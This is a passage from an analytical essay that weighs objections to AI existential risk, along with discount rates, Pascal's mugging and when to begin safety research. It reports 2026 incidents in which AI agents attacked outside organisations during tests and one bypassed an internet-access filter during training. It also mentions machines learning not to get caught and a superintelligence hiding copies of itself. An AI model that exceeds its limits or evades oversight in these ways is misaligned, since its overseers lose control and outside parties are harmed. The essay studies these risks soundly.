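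Brooks was right about the Roomba, but his confidence about the timing is hard to reconcile with his own evidence. He cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions as proof that "no one knows, they just guess", which would make his own estimate of centuries a guess too. The word "malevolent" also makes the danger sound less likely than it is. The machine that Steven Byrnes fears has no ill will towards anyone, and a very capable machine would be alarming even if it were only as indifferent to people as a Roomba is.

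### Is it too early to do useful work?

Ng's case for leaving the problem alone can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful safety work depends on knowing roughly how the dangerous machine will work.
2. Nobody knows that yet.
3. Researchers will know much more when such a machine is close.
4. Therefore, safety work should wait.

In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first essay of his series, Byrnes grants that safety research will get easier as people learn more about AGI, and easier still when they have AGI code to test. But he gives three reasons to start early.

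One reason is that early choices of research direction help determine which machine people build. If one route to AGI is much more dangerous than another, researchers need to find that out before they spend twenty years and a great deal of money on the dangerous one. George wants to discover how the cortex learns. In his answer to George, Byrnes asked him to work first on how to give such a machine decent motives, and then return to the cortex. That request is useful only if it comes before the discovery.

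Byrnes's second reason is that nobody knows how long the safety research will take. Some approaches need a machine that behaves well in situations unlike its training, including ones that somebody has chosen to make it fail. Researchers have been trying for many years to get ordinary neural networks to do this, without success. Other approaches might need a map of the connections in a human brain, which Byrnes thinks is decades away. More researchers could shorten some of this work, but steps that depend on earlier results have to wait for them.

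The third reason is that consensus forms slowly. Even a correct argument that a design is dangerous may take years to convince the people who would have to give it up. Those who profit from the design will resist, and laws and treaties take even longer.

These reasons don't show that all early work is worth doing. Most safeguards designed for the rule-based programs of 1985 would be useless for an LLM. Today's work on brain-like machines could also be wasted if Byrnes is wrong about how the cortex learns.

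But Ng's second premise is weaker for a brain-like machine than for AGI in general, because researchers can already study a working example, the human brain. In arguing that AGI was far off, Ng told Splinter that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated much worse, so "the human's learning algorithm is very different". Programs have since become very good translators by reading even more text, so they could improve without that algorithm. The human algorithm may still be missing, but researchers already know some things about it, including that people learn from rewards and plan ahead. That is enough for Byrnes to identify the problem of faulty reward functions and begin work on it.

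Stuart Russell has also objected to the comparison with overpopulation on Mars. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that a better one would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Overpopulation would build up over generations, and the settlers could deal with it as it grew, but they would need air within minutes of landing. Which comparison fits better depends on how soon the danger would begin after the machine arrived.

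### Would people see the danger coming?

George thinks there would be time. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, he suggested that AI will develop gradually, and that people will notice problems and adapt as they arise. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a more detailed version, which they call the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. In brief:

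1. A superintelligent machine could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people decide whether to build the machine, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and leave it switched on once it becomes a threat.
3. People can intervene at every checkpoint.
4. Therefore, people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

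Swoboda and colleagues assembled this argument from several writers. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would preserve people because it would need them to supply its chips and electricity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked whether people wouldn't notice if a machine was trying to exterminate them, and then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of people misusing it.

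Shermer used the same idea when he wrote that every doomsday story is a long chain of ifs, any of which could fail. He quoted the robotics engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts consuming resources, and nobody succeeds in shutting it down. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but at 80% per step it rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. We therefore learn little from the number of steps without an estimate of how likely each one is.

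The chain of conditions may also be too long. A large number of machines no cleverer than capable people might be dangerous without fully understanding themselves or becoming superintelligent. Without those two steps, the figures rise to 12.5% and 51%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why such a list can't settle the matter by itself.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after the machine is built would help much. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, win people over, break into military networks, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Shutting it down could also do widespread damage if power grids and banks depended on it.

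The strength of this part of their reply depends largely on defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in almost every field. A machine only as good as a skilled hacker would find all of this difficult, and pulling the plug might well stop it. The later checkpoints are therefore worth having against the first dangerous machines, even if they would fail against later ones.

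They find the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build the machine at all, more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. They might not recognise the danger, because AI systems have often gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and a method for looking inside a network can yield a convincing but wrong explanation. They also might not agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues note that when the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no laboratory joined it. Co-author Risto Uuk works for that institute, but the laboratories' response is not in dispute.

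The argument is also less reassuring than people take it to be, because being able to prevent a catastrophe doesn't mean that people will. When someone says "we" will stop building such machines until they are safe, Byrnes asks who "we" are. If he is right that a single gaming card could run a brain-like AGI, a hobbyist at home could keep going even if every government and large company had agreed to stop. A machine also doesn't need anyone to give it power. Byrnes points out that Warren Buffett got a hundred billion dollars through his own efforts, without anyone deciding to give it to him.

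Byrnes agrees with George that development will be gradual, but his main answer is that hardly anyone will be watching for most of it. George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI, yet only a tiny fraction of researchers, and even fewer politicians, follow his work. Byrnes expects a new algorithm to attract wide attention only when it uses language or controls robots much better than existing systems do. It might become dangerous a couple of years after that, or immediately.

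He thinks the interval would be short because engineers could use their existing chips and software for the new algorithm right away, and he guesses that training would take months rather than the years of a human childhood. He also thinks the world would already have enough chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of such machines at human speed.

One of George's own comparisons supports Byrnes. George likens LLMs to airships, their makers to the successful zeppelin companies of the early 1900s, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. He expects his approach to win eventually, although it works much worse for now. If he is right, most people will be paying attention to LLMs when brain-like machines first succeed. But the comparison also supports George. The Wrights first flew in 1903, and more than ten years passed before aeroplanes mattered much in war, so people had time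 to see what they might become.

Attention might also come sooner than Byrnes expects. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model could do little except solve puzzles, yet other researchers soon examined how it worked. After the success of LLMs, many investors and rival laboratories are looking for the next big idea. But they would be looking for something to build, and may not use the extra time to work on safety.

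Byrnes doubts that governments would use it well either. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he recalls, the American government prevented scientists from testing people for the virus, while commentators mocked the fear of it by comparing the deaths so far with deaths from flu. A number that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month, so the comparison was soon worthless. Byrnes fears that people will likewise take small AI accidents as proof that AI causes only small accidents, and will fix each one without asking what it implies about more powerful machines.

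Shermer also quoted the writer Michael Chorost, who argued that an AI that wants anything will live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from people when it behaves badly. But if people punish a machine only when they catch it misbehaving, it may learn not to get caught. George's hope depends on people being able to see what the machine is doing.

### Does distance make the danger unimportant?

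Brooks relied less on people's ability to react than on how long the wait would be. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI is centuries away.
2. Other serious dangers will arrive much sooner.
3. People should deal with the nearer dangers and leave the distant one to their descendants.
4. Therefore, AGI deserves no concern now.

The blog post *AI has been delayed* quotes a May 2019 essay in which Brooks, after looking at the slow progress of self-driving cars, predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2300. He listed climate change and plastics among the threats that would reach humanity first. In an interview carried by Luckbox, he told the writer Martin Ford that some things take hundreds of years. He added that people in many periods have believed they were living at the critical time, and that he saw no evidence that this was true of our own.

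That is a fair warning against self-importance, and a good reason to ask for strong evidence before announcing a turning point. But it doesn't show that turning points never come, since physicists in 1945 correctly thought they were living through one.

Russell replies in *Human Compatible* with a story, which Time recounts. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and it gets an automatic response saying that humanity is out of the office and will answer when it returns.

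The story works because nobody would think that a wait of 30 to 50 years was a good reason to ignore a message that aliens were coming. Many people alive today would live to see them land, and so would their children. Anyone who would start preparing for the aliens can't dismiss the threat from a brain-like machine merely because it is equally far off.

Russell's aliens differ from a brain-like machine in ways that favour Brooks. They are certain to come, and they have given a date. People can't cancel the visit or learn much about the aliens before they land, whereas people will build the machine themselves and can study each version. The story also leaves open whether the aliens are dangerous. It therefore counts only against someone who dismisses a threat solely because it is far off. It is weaker with Brooks's own dates, since a message announcing visitors in 2300 would alarm people much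 less.

The premise that nearer dangers should come first is also too strict. Governments plan tens of thousands of years ahead when they choose sites for burying nuclear waste, while also running hospitals. A few hundred people working on a distant danger would hardly delay work on the climate. How much weight a distant harm should get is a question about discounting that requires numerical estimates.

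Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), adds a practical objection to confidence in Brooks's first premise. He writes that nobody knows when AGI will come, and that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take years and sometimes decades to put in place. Waiting until the date is clear may therefore leave too little time. He asks for "planning with that uncertainty", which means being ready for an early arrival without assuming it will happen.

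### Does alarm do harm of its own?

Some of these writers had a further reason for wanting the warnings to stop:

1. Public alarm about AI encourages hype, leads to bad rules and makes people hostile to researchers.
2. The danger is too far away for alarm to do any good.
3. Therefore, people should stop raising the alarm.

Bengio made this case himself in 2015, when he told Popular Science that people in his field worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it confused the public and might drive away investors and students or, worse, lead an unbalanced person who believed the warnings to attack researchers.

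The fear that talk of doom would drive investors away turned out to be wrong. Popular Science counted as many as 170 start-ups pursuing AI in January 2015, and investment in the field has grown enormously since then. Other critics now complain that such talk attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings had caused the boom. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI funding, which rose almost eightfold in a single year, to $25.2 billion in 2023.

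The history of the companies provides better evidence of a link. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what would happen if others controlled the technology. People who left OpenAI over similar concerns later founded Anthropic. The warnings may not have persuaded many investors, but they helped create two of the companies now racing each other. People who want to warn others should take that drawback seriously.

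There is little evidence either way on whether alarm leads to bad rules. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He worried it would burden the state's companies and thought it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Someone could cite this as an example of alarm producing a poor bill or of the political system stopping one.

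Bengio's fear about attacks looks better founded. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, though one case doesn't show how much the warnings increase the danger to researchers.

In Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI*, John Browne, a former chief executive of the oil company BP, argued against talking only about AI's dangers. If people had heard nothing about early twentieth-century physics except warnings of nuclear war, he wrote, the world would have missed the discoveries that came from understanding the atom. He quoted Fei-Fei Li, who told him that it wasn't healthy just to preach "a kind of dystopia". His claim about physics can't be tested. Physicists did issue dire warnings about nuclear war after 1945, and physics still flourished, but those warnings were never the only thing people heard.

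Browne opposed alarm but supported preparation, including regulation. He praised Russell's research on machines that let people switch them off because they are uncertain about their objectives. Byrnes thinks the danger is very serious, but he is not calling for alarm in any ordinary sense either. In his answer to George, he said he was basically unenthusiastic about governments regulating large AI training runs at that point. He mainly wanted talented researchers to work on the machine's motives. So even if alarm does harm, that is no reason to neglect the technical work.

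Alarm is harder to separate from preparation when a safeguard needs public support, because a legislature is unlikely to pass a law against a danger that voters have never heard of. The second premise holds only if the machine is distant. If it might come within twenty years, a warning could do a lot of good, and that good would have to be weighed against the harm warnings cause.

### Who has changed his mind?

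Bengio has changed his mind more than anyone else in this group. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, he was publicly warning of catastrophe. In 2024 he explained that before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers had not expected a system with its abilities for decades. He now criticises people who talk as though AI will stay at its present level. He puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high and nobody knows how to ensure that a machine cleverer than people would behave as intended. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs.

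Bengio's reversal doesn't prove that the danger is near. Yann LeCun, an equally distinguished researcher, saw the same systems and was not persuaded. But Bengio's new argument requires only that nobody can rule out a near danger, and his own mistaken expectation is evidence that nobody can.

In 2015 Popular Science reported that LeCun considered human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, but ten years later he started a company to pursue his own design for an intelligent machine.

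Brooks's views have changed less. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that he considers LLMs masterly producers of bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk indifferent to the truth. In January 2026, Hiltzik's *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* quoted him as saying that a robot that seemed even as intelligent and attentive as a dog would be much harder to make than most people imagine.

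Brooks keeps a public record of his forecasts, which few others in this debate have done. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) covers what had surprised him and what he had missed eight years earlier. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables of dated predictions he had been marking since 2018. Few of the dates were still to come, and many things had gone in directions that nobody expected. This honest admission after eight and a half years makes a forecast that reaches to 2300 look very bold.

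Ng still thinks that people exaggerate. In a talk at the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2025, he called AGI overhyped.

### What do the pauses of 2026 change?

In the summer of 2026, some AI companies began to stop parts of their own work. The immediate cause was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during one of OpenAI's tests. People did notice, as Schmidt had said they would, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. But OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and coverage in Fortune say that OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

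OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

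On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security.

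Eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

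These events seriously weaken the premise that AI of every kind is centuries from being able to endanger anyone. Ng said in 2015 that he saw no path from the software people were then writing to software that turns evil. The agents of 2026 did harmful things their makers had not intended, whether or not we call them evil. A company may benefit from making its products sound powerful, but shelving a product costs money, so the pauses are better evidence of real concern than a speech would be.

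They say much less about how far off brain-like machines are, because the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic paused are LLMs.

The evidence is mixed for George's hope that people will notice trouble and adapt. Companies saw a problem and stopped, which none of them did in response to the pause letter of 2023. But each company decided for itself, the August pauses lasted only weeks, and another agent evaded its restrictions in September. Competition also remains strong. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

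The makers of the 2026 agents also had an incident to respond to, but a machine that waited longer before acting might not give its makers that chance. The small groups looking for the cortex's algorithm have had no such incident to learn from, because nothing they have built is yet capable enough to cause one.

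## How should a distant danger be weighed, and when should preparation begin?

Rodney Brooks would leave a danger that is centuries away to the people who will live closer to it, while Stuart Russell would start preparing at once if aliens were due in 30 to 50 years. A government choosing between them has to decide how much a distant catastrophe counts compared with a near one, and whether work on the danger would do more good now or later. Even a danger that matters enormously can be worth leaving alone for ten years if people will know much better by then what to do about it.

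Economists usually begin with the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone has an expected loss of 80 million lives. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 8 million. Although in this example either everyone dies or nobody does, the expected loss is useful for comparing the danger with others, such as a 50% chance of an epidemic that would kill 10 million people, which has an expected loss of 5 million.

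### How much weight does distance remove?

At a discount rate of zero, as Cowen explains in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), the future counts for as much as the present. At a yearly rate r, a harm t years away keeps only this share of its weight:

1/(1 + r)ᵗ

| Years until the harm | Weight left at 1% a year | Weight left at 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 74% | 41% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |
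| 200 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 274 (the year 2300, Brooks's earliest date for AGI) | 7% | 0.03% |

Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. Ramsey wanted to know how much of its output a nation should save for the future, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. The formula is

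r = δ + ηg

Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay, merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. How quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer is measured by η (eta). If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and g at 2% a year, the discount rate is 1% + 1 × 2%, or 3%.

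The growth term is a good reason to discount money, because if our grandchildren are richer than we are, losing a dollar will hurt them less. It gives no reason to discount their lives, since wealth won't make dying any less bad for them. That leaves δ, which economists disagree about. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity will go extinct. His critic William Nordhaus preferred 1.5%. A death thirty years from now keeps 97% of its weight at Stern's rate and 64% at Nordhaus's.

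In his 1928 paper on saving, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed the practice on weak imagination. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit defended the same view in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). They asked the reader to imagine learning at 21 that she must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At any ordinary discount rate, Cleopatra's dessert would have outweighed a death two thousand years later.

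Cowen and Parfit thought that people who discount for time usually have some other reason in mind, such as the uncertainty of distant events. They wanted people to count each reason separately, since none of them grows by a fixed percentage every year. Someone who thinks brain-like machines may never arrive should assign their arrival a lower probability. If she also discounts the harm because distant events are uncertain, she counts the same doubt twice.

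Ramsey seems to have felt differently in private. A few years before the paper, he told the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, that the world would cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that its present value was almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving the Apostles his personal discount rate, while the paper gave the rate a society should use.

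The economist Kenneth Arrow made the best-known argument on the other side. Suppose one generation can make a sacrifice that brings a small benefit to every later generation, forever. If δ is zero, the benefits add up without limit, and the first generation ought to give up nearly everything it has. Arrow thought that no morality could demand this, and that people may reasonably give more weight to themselves and those close to them.

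*The only ethical argument for positive delta* reports that most moral philosophers still think δ, the rate at which future welfare is discounted simply because it comes later, should be zero. Mogensen suspects that they have neglected "agent-relative" reasons, which depend on a person's own relationships. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, and a generation might similarly favour its children over its remote descendants. But the mother may not poison the stranger's child, and Parfit had objected that this kind of partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms.

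Parfit's objection is strong against people who would build a dangerous machine, because they would be imposing the harm. It is weaker against a government that declines to pay for safety research, because that is closer to withholding help. Even if people may favour their own relations, this gives little reason to discount a danger thirty years away, since most of the victims would be people already alive or their children.

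Over a few decades, the discount rate matters much less than the probability assigned to the danger. Lowering the rate from 3% to 1% a year less than doubles the weight of a catastrophe thirty years away. In the eight-week debate described earlier, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%. The concerned participants' median was 20%, more than 160 times as high. The discount rate would have to be almost 19% a year to reduce the weight of a harm thirty years away by that much.

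Raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% cuts the weight of a harm two hundred years away about fiftyfold. Arrow pointed out that even a modest rate gives almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years ahead, and that governments that require nuclear waste to be safe for ten thousand years are therefore hardly discounting at all. If Brooks is right about 2300, his advice to leave AGI alone follows easily from a 3% discount rate on lives, but not from a rate of zero.

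### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

Expected loss gives strange results when the possible loss has no limit. Nick Bostrom once described what he considered a conservative future, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save

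10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million people on average. Any project with the slightest chance of preventing extinction seems to beat feeding the hungry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the underlying problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness was a good reason to believe in God. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Suppose the wallet holds 10 coins and Pascal sees one chance in a trillion that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises 20 trillion coins, the expected payment is 20 coins, so Pascal ought to hand over the wallet. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more.

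Some philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, would ignore probabilities below some threshold. But someone who ignored every one-in-a-million risk would ignore a million separate risks of that size, even though the chance that at least one of them would happen is about 63%. Another answer is that larger promises are less believable because fewer people could keep them. That is sensible advice about muggers, but it works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and nobody has shown that it always does.

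Risk aversion doesn't settle the matter either, because it can support both choices. A donor who wants to be sure of saving somebody will prefer to buy mosquito nets, while a government that fears the worst outcome will want to pay for protection against extinction.

### Is the future really that large?

David Thorstad, who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, also thinks that calculations like Bostrom's are badly wrong. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better and that later lives count fully, but objects to the arithmetic.

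Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would exist only if humanity survived ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in each century, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)^10,000,000. That chance reaches one in a hundred million only if r is below about two in a million. Writers who are worried about the far future often put the present risk at 15% to 20% a century. Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction could therefore require people to make every century about a hundred thousand times safer than this one. Nobody alive today can do much about dangers in the year 50,000.

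Thorstad adds that calculations about a single danger tend to leave out the others. If the total risk is 20% a century, humanity would complete only (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 more centuries on average. Bostrom's billion people would then have about 4 billion successors instead of 10¹⁶. At a risk of 1% a century, they would have about 100 billion.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Call the value of one century of human life v, and the expected value of the whole future V. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, and then has that century's value plus a future just like the one it faced before:

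V = (1 − r)(v + V), so V = v(1 − r)/r

If people removed all the risk from this century and none from later ones, the value would rise from V to v + V. The gain is one century of human life, which is a great deal, and it is the same whether r is 1% or 20%. Describing the world as more dangerous therefore doesn't make the work more valuable, since a future full of other dangers is worth less to save. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) likewise describes a simple model on which the value of reducing the risk is large but not overwhelming.

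Thorstad applied these corrections to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable assumptions about that risk, saving a year of life cost between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% a century and counted only the reduction in this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

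His remaining objection is that the future population may be much smaller than the Earth could support. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and about 2.3 by 2022, and for decades most rich countries have had too few births to replace their populations. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settled at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Both that projection and the assumption that people will fill the planet for a billion years are very uncertain.

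The usual reply is that humanity may be in an unusually dangerous period and may become much safer afterwards, perhaps because it has settled other planets or is protected by well-behaved AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity will last long enough to reach it. Bostrom's figure then falls only a hundredfold, from 10¹⁶ lives to 10¹⁴, still enough to outweigh almost anything. Thorstad thinks a permanent drop in risk is unlikely. The reply also risks repeating the mugging, because anyone who finds 10¹⁴ lives too few can point to a smaller chance of a larger future.

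This barely affects the case for protecting people already alive. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, whether humanity would otherwise have lasted four centuries or ten million.

### Are the probabilities tiny?

A 1% chance is far higher than the chance that the mugger will pay. Many people insure their homes against fire even though the chance of one in any given year is below 1%. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point about AI in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that nobody can reasonably put the chance of superintelligence within five years below 1%, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes, without appealing to trillions of future people, that such a risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

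One commenter, an AI researcher, rejected the 1%. He argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far lower unless there is good evidence for it, and that progress in LLMs isn't good evidence because LLMs can't work out what they need to learn and then learn it efficiently. Another commenter tried a deliberately cautious estimate. He started with a 25% chance over the next century, or about 2.5% a decade, and divided that by five for the next ten years. He thought the resulting 0.5% was enough to worry about.

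Chappell has the stronger argument here. A forecaster would need very good evidence to put the probability far below 1%, and the record of AI forecasts shows that people rarely have it. But his 1% is only the chance that the technology arrives. If it then had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.1%. That is an expected loss of 8 million lives, which is much too large to ignore but a tenth of what the 1% figure suggests.

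The probability that any one person makes a difference is even smaller. Suppose a thousand researchers working for their whole careers could lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. Each would lower it by an average of 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, each researcher would save 80,000 lives in expectation. One in 100,000 is a small chance, but safety engineers deal with smaller ones. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair only if there is no real evidence that the research would help, because then the chance of success would be made up, like the mugger's promise.

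### What could people learn by waiting?

Even a large expected loss doesn't mean that work should begin today. Suppose neuroscientists have two equally likely theories of how the cortex learns, and a safeguard designed for one would be useless under the other. In ten years they will know which is right. A team that starts now has a 50% chance of designing the wrong safeguard, while a team that waits will design the right one unless the machine arrives first. In this example, waiting is better if the chance of that is less than 50%.

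The team could also spend the ten years on experiments to find out which theory is right. That might bring the answer forward to year four, and the results would be useful in either case.

The argument for waiting changes when a mistake is irreversible. People who develop a safeguard that turns out to be unneeded have wasted money and years of work, but people who release a machine that escapes their control may never be able to correct the mistake. Economists have argued since the 1970s that someone who expects to learn more should be reluctant to do what can't be undone. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to powerful new technologies in 2024 and found that, if the damage would be irreversible, it may be best for society to adopt them later. So the prospect of learning more is often a better reason to delay the machine than to delay the safeguard.

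Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest account of when to do each kind of work in "The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk" (2014). His main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her part anyway.

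Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. A research field is easier to redirect before it grows large, and a skill learned at 25 is useful for longer than one learned at 55. An hour spent recruiting people can bring in many hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in order, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next, and adding people can't speed it up much. Ord was least sure about this last point, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

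Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while an hour spent recruiting people or choosing a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended focusing on recruitment and direction for about a decade, then shifting toward specific research. He allowed for some early research because people need it to find out whether a danger is real and to persuade other scientists to take it seriously.

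These were guesses. Ord's advice to build a movement also has risks that he partly foresaw, such as attracting people who change its aims. He expected most of the danger from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. The decade he set aside for preparation ended in 2024, so by his timetable there is now a stronger case for specific research than when he wrote.

### A safeguard that takes fifteen years

The cost of waiting depends on the lead time. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a safeguard takes 15 years to develop, and that in every year the machine has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't arrived already. The average wait is 50 years. If people start work after a delay of d years, the chance that the machine arrives before they finish is

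1 − e^(−(d + 15)/50)

where e is about 2.718. If they start now, d is zero and the chance of being too late is 26%. If they start in ten years, it is 39%.

Many people would expect an average wait of 50 years to leave plenty of time for a 15-year project. But an average of 50 years includes many early arrivals along with some very late ones, and about a quarter of the arrivals come within the first 15 years. The result depends on how long people expect to wait:

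| Average wait for the machine | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 53% | 71% |
| 50 years | 26% | 39% |
| 300 years | 5% | 8% |

With an average wait of 50 years, the ten-year delay adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of being too late. If a machine without the safeguard has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the delay adds about 1.3 percentage points to the risk of extinction. With an average wait of 300 years, it adds about 0.3 points. Brooks's long timescale therefore makes delay much less dangerous, but delay still adds some risk if the machine could come early. If he is certain that it can't come before 2300, the delay adds no risk.

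Waiting could still be better if later researchers worked faster. To finish sooner than a team that starts today, a team that starts in ten years would have to do 15 years' work in less than five, which means working more than three times as fast. The required speed depends on the length of the project, not on when the machine arrives. For a 40-year safeguard, the later team would have to work just over a third faster, because ten years is a smaller share of the project. If the safeguard takes ten years or less, the later team couldn't finish first at any speed.

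Although Ord's guess that later research may be worth more than ten times as much seems to exceed this threshold easily, he was comparing the value of an hour's work, and much of that value comes from choosing the right problem. If a safeguard needs five experiments that each take three years, knowing the right problem may prevent four wasted projects without shortening any of the experiments. AI systems that can do research might make later work much faster, but they might also bring the machine itself sooner, and the example assumes its date is fixed.

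Early work also makes later work faster. One of Steven Byrnes's reasons for starting now is to influence which machine people build, and a team that does nothing for ten years can't do that. A small group could begin the slow steps today while most researchers wait for better information.

Reliable warnings would change the calculation most. If people could always tell 15 years ahead that the machine was coming, they could safely wait for the warning before starting the safeguard, which takes 15 years. With only two years' warning, they would have to start long before it came.

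### How much would it be worth paying?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to estimate how much to spend on preparation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the value that American agencies place on an average life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger will come within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending achieves. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

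His full model follows a typical American who is 40 years old, expects to live another 40 years and cares only about herself. AI brings a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Money can remove at most half of this risk. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and spending another would remove half of what was left. If the country spends a share s of its GDP in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is

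1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10s))

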